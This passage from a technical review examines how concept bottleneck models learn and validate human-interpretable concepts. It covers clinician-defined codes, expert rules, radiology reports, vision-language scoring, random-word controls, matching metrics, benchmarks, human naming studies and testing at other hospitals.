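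A clinician starts each list with one code, such as "generalized anxiety". The software then proposes more codes one at a time, and the clinician accepts or rejects each. To choose a proposal, the software ranks the codes by how much they would improve the prediction and keeps the top 5%. From these, it picks the one most similar to the codes already accepted. Two codes count as similar if they tend to occur in the same patients' records. "Other insomnia" might improve a prediction about psychiatric treatment, but a clinician would not accept it as a sign of anxiety, so it would stay off the list.

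Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this on hospital patients with depression, predicting who would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant, and on restaurant reviews. Both datasets had equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The users were simulated: a program accepted any code or word on a list that the researchers had written in advance. The table shows accuracy after the same number of interactions for the first three methods:

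| Method | Patients: concepts | Patients: prediction | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject codes | 77.8% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 78.0% |
| Label individual examples | 59.8% | 58.1% | 61.2% | 75.3% |
| Topic model steered by key words | 64.8% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 81.1% |
| Random forest, no concepts | – | 67.0% | – | 93.5% |

The method guarantees that the user accepted every code in a definition, but not that the definition is complete. A real clinician might also accept a code that sounds right but mostly occurs in patients without the condition. The restaurant results show how much accuracy a classifier can lose by relying on a few hand-picked concepts.

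This approach doesn't carry over directly to images, because individual pixels have no names to accept or reject. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a method by Yan and colleagues that turns a skin-cancer classifier's features into concept scores. Users take part in the training, which helps to find and remove misleading features.

### Rules from experts

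Experts can also supply rules about how concepts relate to one another. *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2024) builds these rules into the network so that its output can never break them. The network assigns a probability to every combination of concept values and task label, and combinations that violate a rule have exactly zero probability.

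Their small example has two species of woodpecker (red-headed and European green), two head colours (red and green) and three bill shapes (chisel, dagger and all-purpose), which makes 12 combinations. The rule is that a bird with a red head and a dagger or all-purpose bill is a red-headed woodpecker. This excludes the two combinations in which a green woodpecker has a red head and either of those bills. Such rules can make up for missing labels. If a training image has only the labels "green woodpecker" and "red head", the rule implies that the bill is a chisel.

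A hard rule allows no exceptions. European green woodpeckers have a red crown, so an annotator might describe one as having a red head and a dagger bill. The model could not accept both features and the species together, however many photographs supported them. Rules also constrain only the relations between concepts. "No patient is both on room air and on oxygen" remains true if an extractor swaps the two concepts, so some labels are still needed to fix their meanings.

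As with ProbChecklist, listing all the combinations becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. Konstantinov and Utkin partly avoid this by describing the permitted probabilities with a set of inequalities, which can be much shorter than the list.

### Learning from reports

Radiologists write a report for each x-ray, so hospitals already have text describing many of their images. *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) uses these reports in place of concept labels during training. The system, XCB, trains two concept bottleneck models side by side. One predicts the diagnosis from the image and the other from the report, both through the same number of binary concepts. A regulariser penalises disagreement between the two sets of concepts. After training, only the image model is used, so new patients don't need a report.

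The regulariser is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For N concepts with image scores f_i, text scores t_i and averages m_i = (f_i + t_i)/2, it is

(1/N) · Σ_i [ f_i log(f_i/m_i) + (1 − f_i) log((1 − f_i)/(1 − m_i)) + t_i log(t_i/m_i) + (1 − t_i) log((1 − t_i)/(1 − m_i)) ].

If the image model gives a concept 0.9 and the text model gives it 0.8, that concept adds 0.02 to the sum. If the text model gives it 0.2 instead, the concept adds 0.55. Keeping an image concept that depends on something no report mentions, such as a serial number in the corner, therefore adds a lot to the sum.

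Agreement between the two models would not by itself prevent every concept from becoming a copy of the diagnosis, because the models could still agree perfectly. XCB discourages this by making the concepts compete for the words in the report and by penalising concepts that draw on similar text.

Alukaev and colleagues measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each learned concept captures at most one of the attributes that people had annotated. They compared XCB with an ordinary network and with a concept bottleneck model trained on those attributes:

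| Model | Shapes: task F1 | Shapes: disentanglement | Birds: task F1 | Birds: disentanglement | Chest x-rays: task F1 | Chest x-rays: disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the attributes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| XCB | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

XCB's concepts were clearly better separated on generated shapes. But a program wrote the captions for the shapes, and the bird descriptions were the annotated attributes turned into sentences, so the text already contained the concept labels. Only the x-rays had reports written by people, and every model scored close to zero on that dataset. The measure is also doubtful, since the model trained directly on the attributes scored lower than the ordinary network on all three datasets.

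In another test, the researchers wrote the number of the correct class in the corner of every training image and left it out of the test images. XCB's F1 score was higher than the ordinary network's by 0.04 on shapes, 0.01 on birds and 0.02 on x-rays, so the reports made the model slightly less dependent on the misleading number. Replacing 10% of the shape captions with random ones lowered F1 only from 0.96 to 0.94. Consistent omissions are a greater danger, because if radiologists never write down a certain finding, the regulariser makes the image model less likely to learn it.

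### Names scored by a vision-language model

A vision-language model such as CLIP maps images and phrases into the same embedding space, so the cosine similarity between a photograph and the phrase "yellow head" can serve as a concept score without a label for that photograph. Oikarinen and colleagues used such scores in 2023 to build the label-free concept bottleneck model. A language model generates the list of concepts, CLIP scores the training images against those concepts, and a new layer on top of any image network learns to reproduce the scores.

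Every concept now has a name from the start, but nothing ensures that the name describes something visible. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists concepts that such systems used to identify birds, including "a Mohs hardness of 10" (the hardness of diamond) and "loud, rasping voice". Images contain no sound, so a high score for a bird's voice must come from something else in the picture. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), general word lists fixed in advance gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher than lists written by a language model, for all four image networks tested.

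General models have also had little training on medical images. MONET is a version of CLIP for dermatology. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, its developers trained it on 105,550 pairs of images and text from medical articles and textbooks. The melanoma review reports that dermatologists confirmed MONET's annotations and that it outperformed models trained on existing concept labels. MONET learned from captions that specialists wrote for other purposes, so in a field with a large illustrated literature, it is a cheap substitute for paying specialists to label images.

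Med-MICN, from Hu, Lai and colleagues' 2024 paper *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification*, turns such scores into yes-or-no labels. The language model GPT-4V proposes concepts for each disease, such as "peripheral ground-glass opacities". BioViL, a medical vision-language model, compares each concept with every position in the image, and Med-MICN then averages the similarities and applies a cut-off. On lung scans for COVID-19, Med-MICN was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the same image network alone and 69.5% for a label-free model. However, its final classifier also receives the image features through a side channel, so the accuracy doesn't show that the concepts alone are sufficient for the diagnosis.

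### Medical concepts without concept labels

Vision-language scores can be poor even when the model is medical. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, compared several models' answers with expert labels for 29 concepts in images of white blood cells and eight in images of skin lesions. BioMedCLIP and ConceptCLIP are medical models:

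| Source of the concept answers | Blood cells: concept F1 | Skin lesions: concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| ConceptCLIP | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Class-level priors | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Training on concept labels | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The fourth row is their own method. Instead of labelling images, an expert estimates how often each concept occurs in each disease, and training makes the extractor's average answers match. For each disease y in a training batch, the penalty is

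Σ_k P(c_k | y) · log(P(c_k | y) / P̄(c_k | y)),

where P is the expert's estimate for concept k and P̄ is the extractor's average score over the images of that disease. An atypical pigment network, for instance, had an estimate of 0.97 for melanoma. Without the penalty, the extractor's average was 0.00, and with it, 0.97.

An expert can fill in such a table in one sitting, but the table doesn't describe individual patients. If a sign occurs in 60% of melanomas, an extractor can keep the penalty low by marking the sign as present in the wrong 60%. If the estimates are close to 0 or 1, an extractor can also predict the disease first and then output the typical concept values for it. A nurse checking the concepts for an unusual patient would then see the typical signs of the disease instead of the patient's own. The high score on blood cells may partly reflect this shortcut, since a cell's type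 reveals much about its shape.

The diagnoses were less reliable than expected from the concept scores. On the skin lesions, a standard head reached an F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for a model trained on concept labels. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset of 200 images and to inaccurate estimates for signs that matter for melanoma. A head that selects one concept at a time, and so can avoid unreliable ones, reached 0.88.

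*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* takes concepts from an image network before naming them, partly because lists written for skin lesions contained items such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". GPT-4.1 labelled images for about $0.14 per concept, or roughly $10 for all 73 skin-lesion concepts. On new images, the extractor's scores predicted GPT-4.1's labels with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81, but no dermatologist checked whether those labels were right.

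### Random words that predict just as well

A model with enough concepts can be accurate even when the concepts are meaningless. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) tested bird classification with concepts made of one to five random English words. With 512 concepts, the random words gave the same accuracy as descriptions written by GPT-3, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) similarly concluded that, for CLIP without a bottleneck, the meaning of the added descriptions probably mattered less than people had assumed.

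*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares relevant concepts with terms from Roman law, used as a control, and with random strings of characters. For one of its four vision-language models, relevant concepts and random strings both produced high scores.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) explains mathematically why a classifier can work with meaningless concepts. Suppose an image network outputs only two features, z₁ and z₂, and two meaningless concepts have the scores a = 2z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂. A linear head can recover both features, because z₁ = (a + b)/3 and z₂ = (a − 2b)/3. It can therefore make the same predictions as a linear head that receives the features directly, whatever the concepts are called.

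In general, let the network have d features and let k concepts be random weighted sums of them. For any linear classifier with weights w on the original features, the best linear head on the concepts has an expected squared error of at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Each added concept lowers the bound by the same amount. The recovery depends on exact scores, so converting them to yes or no prevents it, although a large number of random yes-or-no answers can still reveal a good deal about an image.

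### Limiting how many concepts a decision uses

Srivastava and colleagues propose restricting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) · Σ_i Σ_j [W_ij ≠ 0],

where C is the number of classes and W_ij is the weight of concept j for class i. They recommend five, which a person can inspect. Showing only the five largest weights of an unrestricted model is not equivalent. When the researchers deleted all the other weights from a label-free bird model, 49% of its predictions changed, compared with 0.12% for a model trained with the limit.

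Their own system, VLG-CBM, also replaces CLIP's scores with labels from an object detector. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and the detector draws a box around each one it finds. Concepts that it never finds, such as a bird's voice, should drop out. The table shows accuracy at five concepts per class, with an untrained random layer as the control:

| Concept layer | Birds, CLIP features | Birds, network trained on birds | ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet |
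|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4% | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Label-free | 31.4% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

With CLIP features, a layer of random concepts performs poorly once the number of concepts per class is limited. With features from a network already trained to distinguish bird species, five random concepts per class still give 68.9% accuracy, well above the label-free model, which uses real words. These features are so informative about species that even random mixtures of them are useful.

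*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* found a further problem in how VLG-CBM makes its labels. The detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it, and all other images count as "no". If the random word "gavel" is assigned to cardinals, the detector may mistakenly find a gavel in some photographs of cardinals, but it is never run on photographs of crows to look for one. An extractor trained on these labels therefore learns to recognise cardinals rather than gavels. Even with random words as concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction.

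When the researchers had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell, and real concepts did slightly better than random ones when each prediction used few of them. Their own method beat random words more clearly at three to five concepts per prediction, but most of that advantage was gone by about ten. Even with three to five concepts, random words did much better than guessing.

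For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a limit on the number of concepts offers even less protection, because a single concept that copies the diagnosis satisfies any limit. The labelling has to keep the diagnosis out of the concepts, for instance by asking about every concept for every patient without revealing the diagnosis. Random words used as a control also have to be labelled by the same procedure as the real ones. VLG-CBM beats the random layer by seven percentage points on birds, but random words labelled by its own procedure do about as well, so this lead doesn't show that its words matter.

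## Testing what a learned concept means

Some bird classifiers are about as accurate with random words as with sensible concept names, so neither accuracy nor a plausible name shows what a concept responds to. The most direct test is to compare each concept's predicted values with the true ones, which is possible only if someone has annotated or generated the data.

### Matching learned concepts to true ones

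Concepts learned without labels have only numbers for names, so researchers first have to work out which true concept each one corresponds to. Bortolotti and colleagues did this in their digit experiments by computing the correlation between each learned concept value and each true one, then choosing the one-to-one pairing with the best correlation overall.

Suppose three extractors have learned from readmission labels, and the hospital also knows three facts about each patient. The correlations are:

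| True concept | Learned concept 1 | Learned concept 2 | Learned concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic pain | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Lives alone | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Long stay | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The best pairing matches "long stay" with concept 3, "chronic pain" with concept 2 and "lives alone" with concept 1. Its correlations total 1.6, the highest of the six possible totals. Taking the largest correlations first would still pair "long stay" with concept 3, but it would pair "chronic pain" with concept 1 and leave concept 2 for "lives alone", for a total of 1.3. Ten concepts would have 3.6 million pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

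The next step is to score each pair, usually by

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the correct yes answers, FP the false ones and FN the missed ones. If every concept here is true for 50 of 100 patients, a correlation of 0.4 means that the two concepts agree on 70 patients. Concept 2 is then true for 35 patients with chronic pain and 15 without, and its F1 is 0.70. Concept 1 also scores 0.70, and concept 3 scores 0.90. The average is 0.77, while guessing would give about 0.50.

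The average doesn't show that concept 1 is more closely related to chronic pain than to its partner, "lives alone". It is probably a mixture of the two. The algorithm returns a pairing even when the matches are poor, so the full table of correlations is worth checking. For yes-or-no concepts, researchers should also look for strong negative correlations, because a concept that is always the opposite of "lives alone" has a clear meaning too.

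Bortolotti and colleagues chose the pairing on the same test data they used for scoring. This hardly matters with thousands of digits, but with 16 concepts and 100 patients, some pairs would match well by chance. It would be safer to choose the pairing on one group of patients and score it on another. A low score can also mislead, since a model may have learned a sensible concept that nobody annotated. A high score doesn't rule out leakage or the harmful corrections that Verghese and colleagues studied.

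Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, compute collapse, the share of concept values that a model never uses, as

collapse = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of possible concept values, or of combinations if there are several concepts, and p is the number that the model actually outputs. A checklist whose six items are copies of one prediction outputs only two of the 64 combinations, so its collapse is 0.97. The formula counts a value as used even if it occurs only once, so a few stray outputs can make a collapsed model look healthy.

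### Benchmarks with known concepts

The same paper introduced rsbench, a collection of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks known to allow reasoning shortcuts. Most tasks come with a program that generates new examples, so researchers can control which combinations of concepts appear in training. They can also change the rule afterwards.

In one task, models choose driving actions from generated street scenes. The researchers then changed the rule to that of an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. The table shows F1 scores and collapse:

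| Model | Actions | Concepts | Collapse | Actions, ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Every model did worse under the new rule, and the ordinary network's score fell by half. But the drop is an imperfect measure of concept quality. The concept bottleneck model received about 700 labelled examples and had the best concepts, but its linear head was too simple to predict the actions well under either rule. The last two models have no concept layer, so the researchers had to extract concepts from them after training, which can add noise and lower the concept scores.

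A second task, which uses pictures of coloured shapes, shows an error that the collapse measure does not detect. The CLIP model scored 0.99 on the labels but 0.32 on the concepts, and its collapse was zero. It used all the concept values but assigned many of them to the wrong things.

For most of these tasks, rsbench can also use countrss to count the possible readings of the concepts. If the label is "all three concepts are true" and the data include every combination, there are six readings, one for each order of the concepts. If the label is yes when an odd number of concepts are true, there are 24, because swapping true and false in any two concepts also leaves the label unchanged. With only one training example, the odd-number rule allows 192 readings.

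On real data, matching is only as reliable as the concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets used most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and finds that each has at least one flaw, such as noisy, missing or subjective labels. The dataset of bird photographs, which 72 of the papers use, has all three of these flaws, and correcting a bird's attributes has no clear practical purpose.

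The paper therefore introduces artificial benchmarks. In one, models sort pictures of robots into two types by body parts such as the head, knees and feet. The feet come in ten shapes, but the training images show only six, and the concept list an annotator would draw up from those images covers only those six. Even after the researchers corrected every concept, an ordinary concept bottleneck model correctly classified only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. With the true concept list, it correctly classified 91% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 93% of the others. Matching would not have revealed this problem, because the listed concepts can all be correct while an important one is missing.

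The robot results also show that average accuracy across concepts can mislead. A language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

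The task in a second benchmark is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. When the researchers made the images blurrier, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one error rose from a quarter to more than half. Accuracy that looks excellent for a single concept may therefore be too low for a task that depends on many.

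### Shapes at known positions

Wang and colleagues tested BotCL on generated images that contain up to 15 kinds of shapes. Five of the shapes determine the class, and the other ten are distractions. The researchers know where each shape is, so they can check what a concept's heat map highlights. For each concept and shape, they computed

coverage = share of images with the concept active in which its highlighted area overlaps the shape.

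They then paired concepts with the five relevant shapes so that the total coverage was as high as possible, which is another matching problem. Three scores summarise the result. Completeness measures how well a concept covers its own shape, purity whether it covers only one shape, and distinctiveness how much the concepts differ in what they cover. The comparison method, k-means, groups similar positions in the network's feature map without using the class labels:

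| Method | Concepts | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 5 | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.215 | 0.652 |
| BotCL | 5 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.281 | 0.835 |
| k-means | 15 | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 | 0.747 |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.998 |

With 15 concepts, BotCL classified almost every image correctly, but many of its concepts covered several shapes. The k-means concepts were much purer, but classification with them was much less accurate. BotCL's concepts probably mix shapes because each class is a combination of shapes, so a concept that responds to two of them can be useful for classification. A person who called such a concept "triangle" would be wrong whenever it responded to the other shape.

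BotCL's purity was only 0.453 when it had five concepts, although five pure concepts would be enough for this task. ProbChecklist had the same difficulty on the four-digit test when it had one concept per image.

Coverage depends only on images in which the concept is active, so a concept that responded to one triangle in a hundred would have perfect coverage if it never highlighted anything else. The overlap also doesn't show which property of the highlighted area matters, and neither does a prototype's patch.

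### Asking people to name a concept

Nobody knows the true concepts for most photographs, so Wang and colleagues asked online workers, 20 for each digit concept and 30 for each bird concept. The workers looked at images with the concept's region highlighted and chose phrases from a fixed list, or "none of them" if they could find no consistent element. For comparison, they did the same for regions that the researchers had marked by hand and for random scribbles:

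| Images | Regions | Found a consistent element | Pairs of workers who agreed | Overlap between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Marked by hand | 100% | 83.8% | 0.071 |
| Digits | BotCL | 82.5% | 58.1% | 0.199 |
| Digits | Random | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0.438 |
| Birds | Marked by hand | 94.9% | 59.5% | 0.512 |
| Birds | BotCL | 87.4% | 53.0% | 0.549 |
| Birds | Random | 21.2% | 19.8% | 0.574 |

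The workers clearly found BotCL's regions more meaningful than scribbles. For birds, they agreed on a phrase for BotCL's regions almost as often as for the hand-marked ones. The random rows are a useful control because they show that people sometimes find a pattern where there is none.

The last column measures how similar the answers for different concepts were, so lower is better. This score separates the three kinds of regions well for digits but barely for birds, where the hand-marked regions scored nearly as badly as scribbles. The bird scores are therefore weak evidence that BotCL's bird concepts are distinct.

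Workers can agree on a name for a concept even if the name doesn't match the concept's answers in new cases. Suppose a concept responds to any yellow patch near the top of a photograph. Workers who see it highlighting yellow-headed birds will agree on "yellow head", but the concept will also be true for a brown bird below a yellow flower. A better test would be to give the name to a second group of people and ask them to predict the concept's answers for new photographs, including some with scores close to the cut-off τ.

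Other studies test whether concepts are useful rather than what they mean. In *Clarity* (2026), participants saw a list of up to 70 concepts, coloured by whether they supported the prediction, and judged from the list alone whether the model was right. Without the image, they could not tell if a listed concept was absent from it.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, let participants see the input as well. They ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In the first, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time on their own, 81% with the model's prediction, and 83% when they also saw its six concepts, so the concepts added little overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction.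 Concept names such as "time pressure" may have helped them notice that something did not fit. These concepts had human labels and fixed names from the start, so the result may not apply to concepts that a network has learned by itself.

### Clinicians and new patients

Clinicians have judged learned concepts mostly in small, informal reviews. One intensive-care specialist assessed Wu and colleagues' vasopressor concepts, and four clinicians rated how predictive the questions from BC-LLM seemed. Neither review measured how often a clinician who knows a concept's name could predict its value for a new patient.

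Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, ran a similar test with software in place of clinicians. They used sparse autoencoders to extract concepts from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. An automated procedure described each concept linked to a later disease, and the researchers tested how accurately the description identified the cases in which the concept was active. They called a concept interpretable if this accuracy was at least 75%. This standard is modest, since guessing would be 50% accurate if active and inactive cases were equally common.

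By this standard, 88.6% of the concepts from reports were interpretable, but only 52.5% of those from scans. The descriptions of scan concepts came from the matching reports, so the procedure was unlikely to identify anything that radiologists don't usually write down. For one concept that failed the test, radiologists looked at the scans it retrieved and found badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, so the concept did have a recognisable meaning, at least in those scans. Holland and colleagues don't report how often the radiologists agreed, or whether the description held for patients with middling scores.

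### Changing only the named content

If a concept means "current smoker", changing "smokes daily" to "has never smoked" in a clinical note should turn it from yes to no, while changing the patient's home town should have no effect. The test needs both changes. If the concept flips in 90 of 100 notes after the first change and in 40 after the second, it depends on the smoking text but also on text unrelated to smoking.

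This test can reveal that an extractor infers a bird's tail colour from its head, which matching can't reveal if the two always go together in the data. Schrodi and colleagues ran a simple version of the test by erasing a saw blade, and Raman and colleagues ran another by covering body parts.

It is hard to change only one thing in a real image. Erasing a bone spur from an x-ray may leave a smudge that an extractor could respond to. Artificial data avoid this problem. The robot benchmark can generate 7,680 different robots, so researchers can compare two that differ only in their feet. *Measuring What Matters* describes editing an image to switch a concept on, but as a way for users to correct the model, not to test what the concept means.

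Published figures for medical concepts are scarce. Holland and colleagues covered parts of 15 patients' CT scans to find which regions mattered for the scan concept with the most links to later disease. The important regions were the liver, the veins leading to it, the spleen and the first part of the small intestine. This narrows down the possible meanings, but it doesn't establish whether the concept responds to the size of these organs, their brightness or something else. Researchers need a name for the concept before they can change only the content it names.

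### Retraining with other random seeds

Researchers can also train the network again with a different seed, the number that determines the random starting weights, and check whether it learns the same concepts. They match the two networks' concepts to each other, so they don't need the concepts' true values.

Most published figures are for sparse autoencoders, and they suggest that small sets of concepts are more stable than large ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match after retraining when the autoencoder had 512 features, compared with 87.0% for 4,096 features and 54.5% for 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for an autoencoder with 15 features, averaged over all pairs of five training runs. Two features counted as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7, so matched features could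 still differ.

Stability also depends on how much the network uses a concept. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) compares five autoencoders with 4,096 concepts each and finds that only the heavily used concepts reliably reappear. In a medical model, a rare but important sign could be among the concepts that do not reappear.

Learned concepts also depend on the network that supplies the features. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), two bird classifiers that differed only in the seed for their final training had an average concept similarity of about 0.89. The average was about 0.80 for classifiers that started from different pretrained networks.

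Although a checklist has few concepts, these figures don't show that its items would be stable. An autoencoder must rebuild a long list of features, which restricts what it can learn far more than a yes-or-no outcome does. The two vasopressor models are a closer comparison, and they had only two of four concepts in common despite being equally accurate.

Concepts that change from run to run may still make sense. On an artificial dataset with several valid sets of concepts, Brown and colleagues' method found all of them. Even a concept that is stable across runs may be a shortcut.

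### Testing at another hospital

A concept may depend on something specific to one hospital, such as a scanner's markings or a standard phrase in its reports. Holland and colleagues therefore applied their extractors, without retraining, to patients at two other sites. Of the descriptions that had passed the test for report concepts, 76.6% also passed at the first site and 86.7% at the second. Nearly a quarter of the concepts that had seemed understood therefore did not keep their described meaning at the first site.

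The researchers also tested whether the links between concepts and later diseases reappeared in other patients. Of 4,463 links found in the original data, 69.3% reappeared among other patients from the original hospital and 74.3% at the first outside site. The second figure is higher, probably because the outside group was nearly five times as large, which makes weak links easier to detect. At the second outside site, where they tested only the concepts from reports and scans, 54.7% reappeared.

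A concept's link to an outcome can hold at other hospitals even if people have misunderstood the concept. For example, a concept that people interpret as "stable white-cell count" but that actually means "no test ordered" could predict recovery at every hospital. Testing the descriptions is therefore more informative about what a concept means than testing the links.

The reverse also happened at the second site, where the concepts from reports predicted disease less well than in the original data, although most of their descriptions still fitted. When the link between a concept and disease weakens, a hospital can refit the head on its own patients. If the concept's meaning has changed, refitting might restore the accuracy, but the item's name on the checklist would still be wrong.
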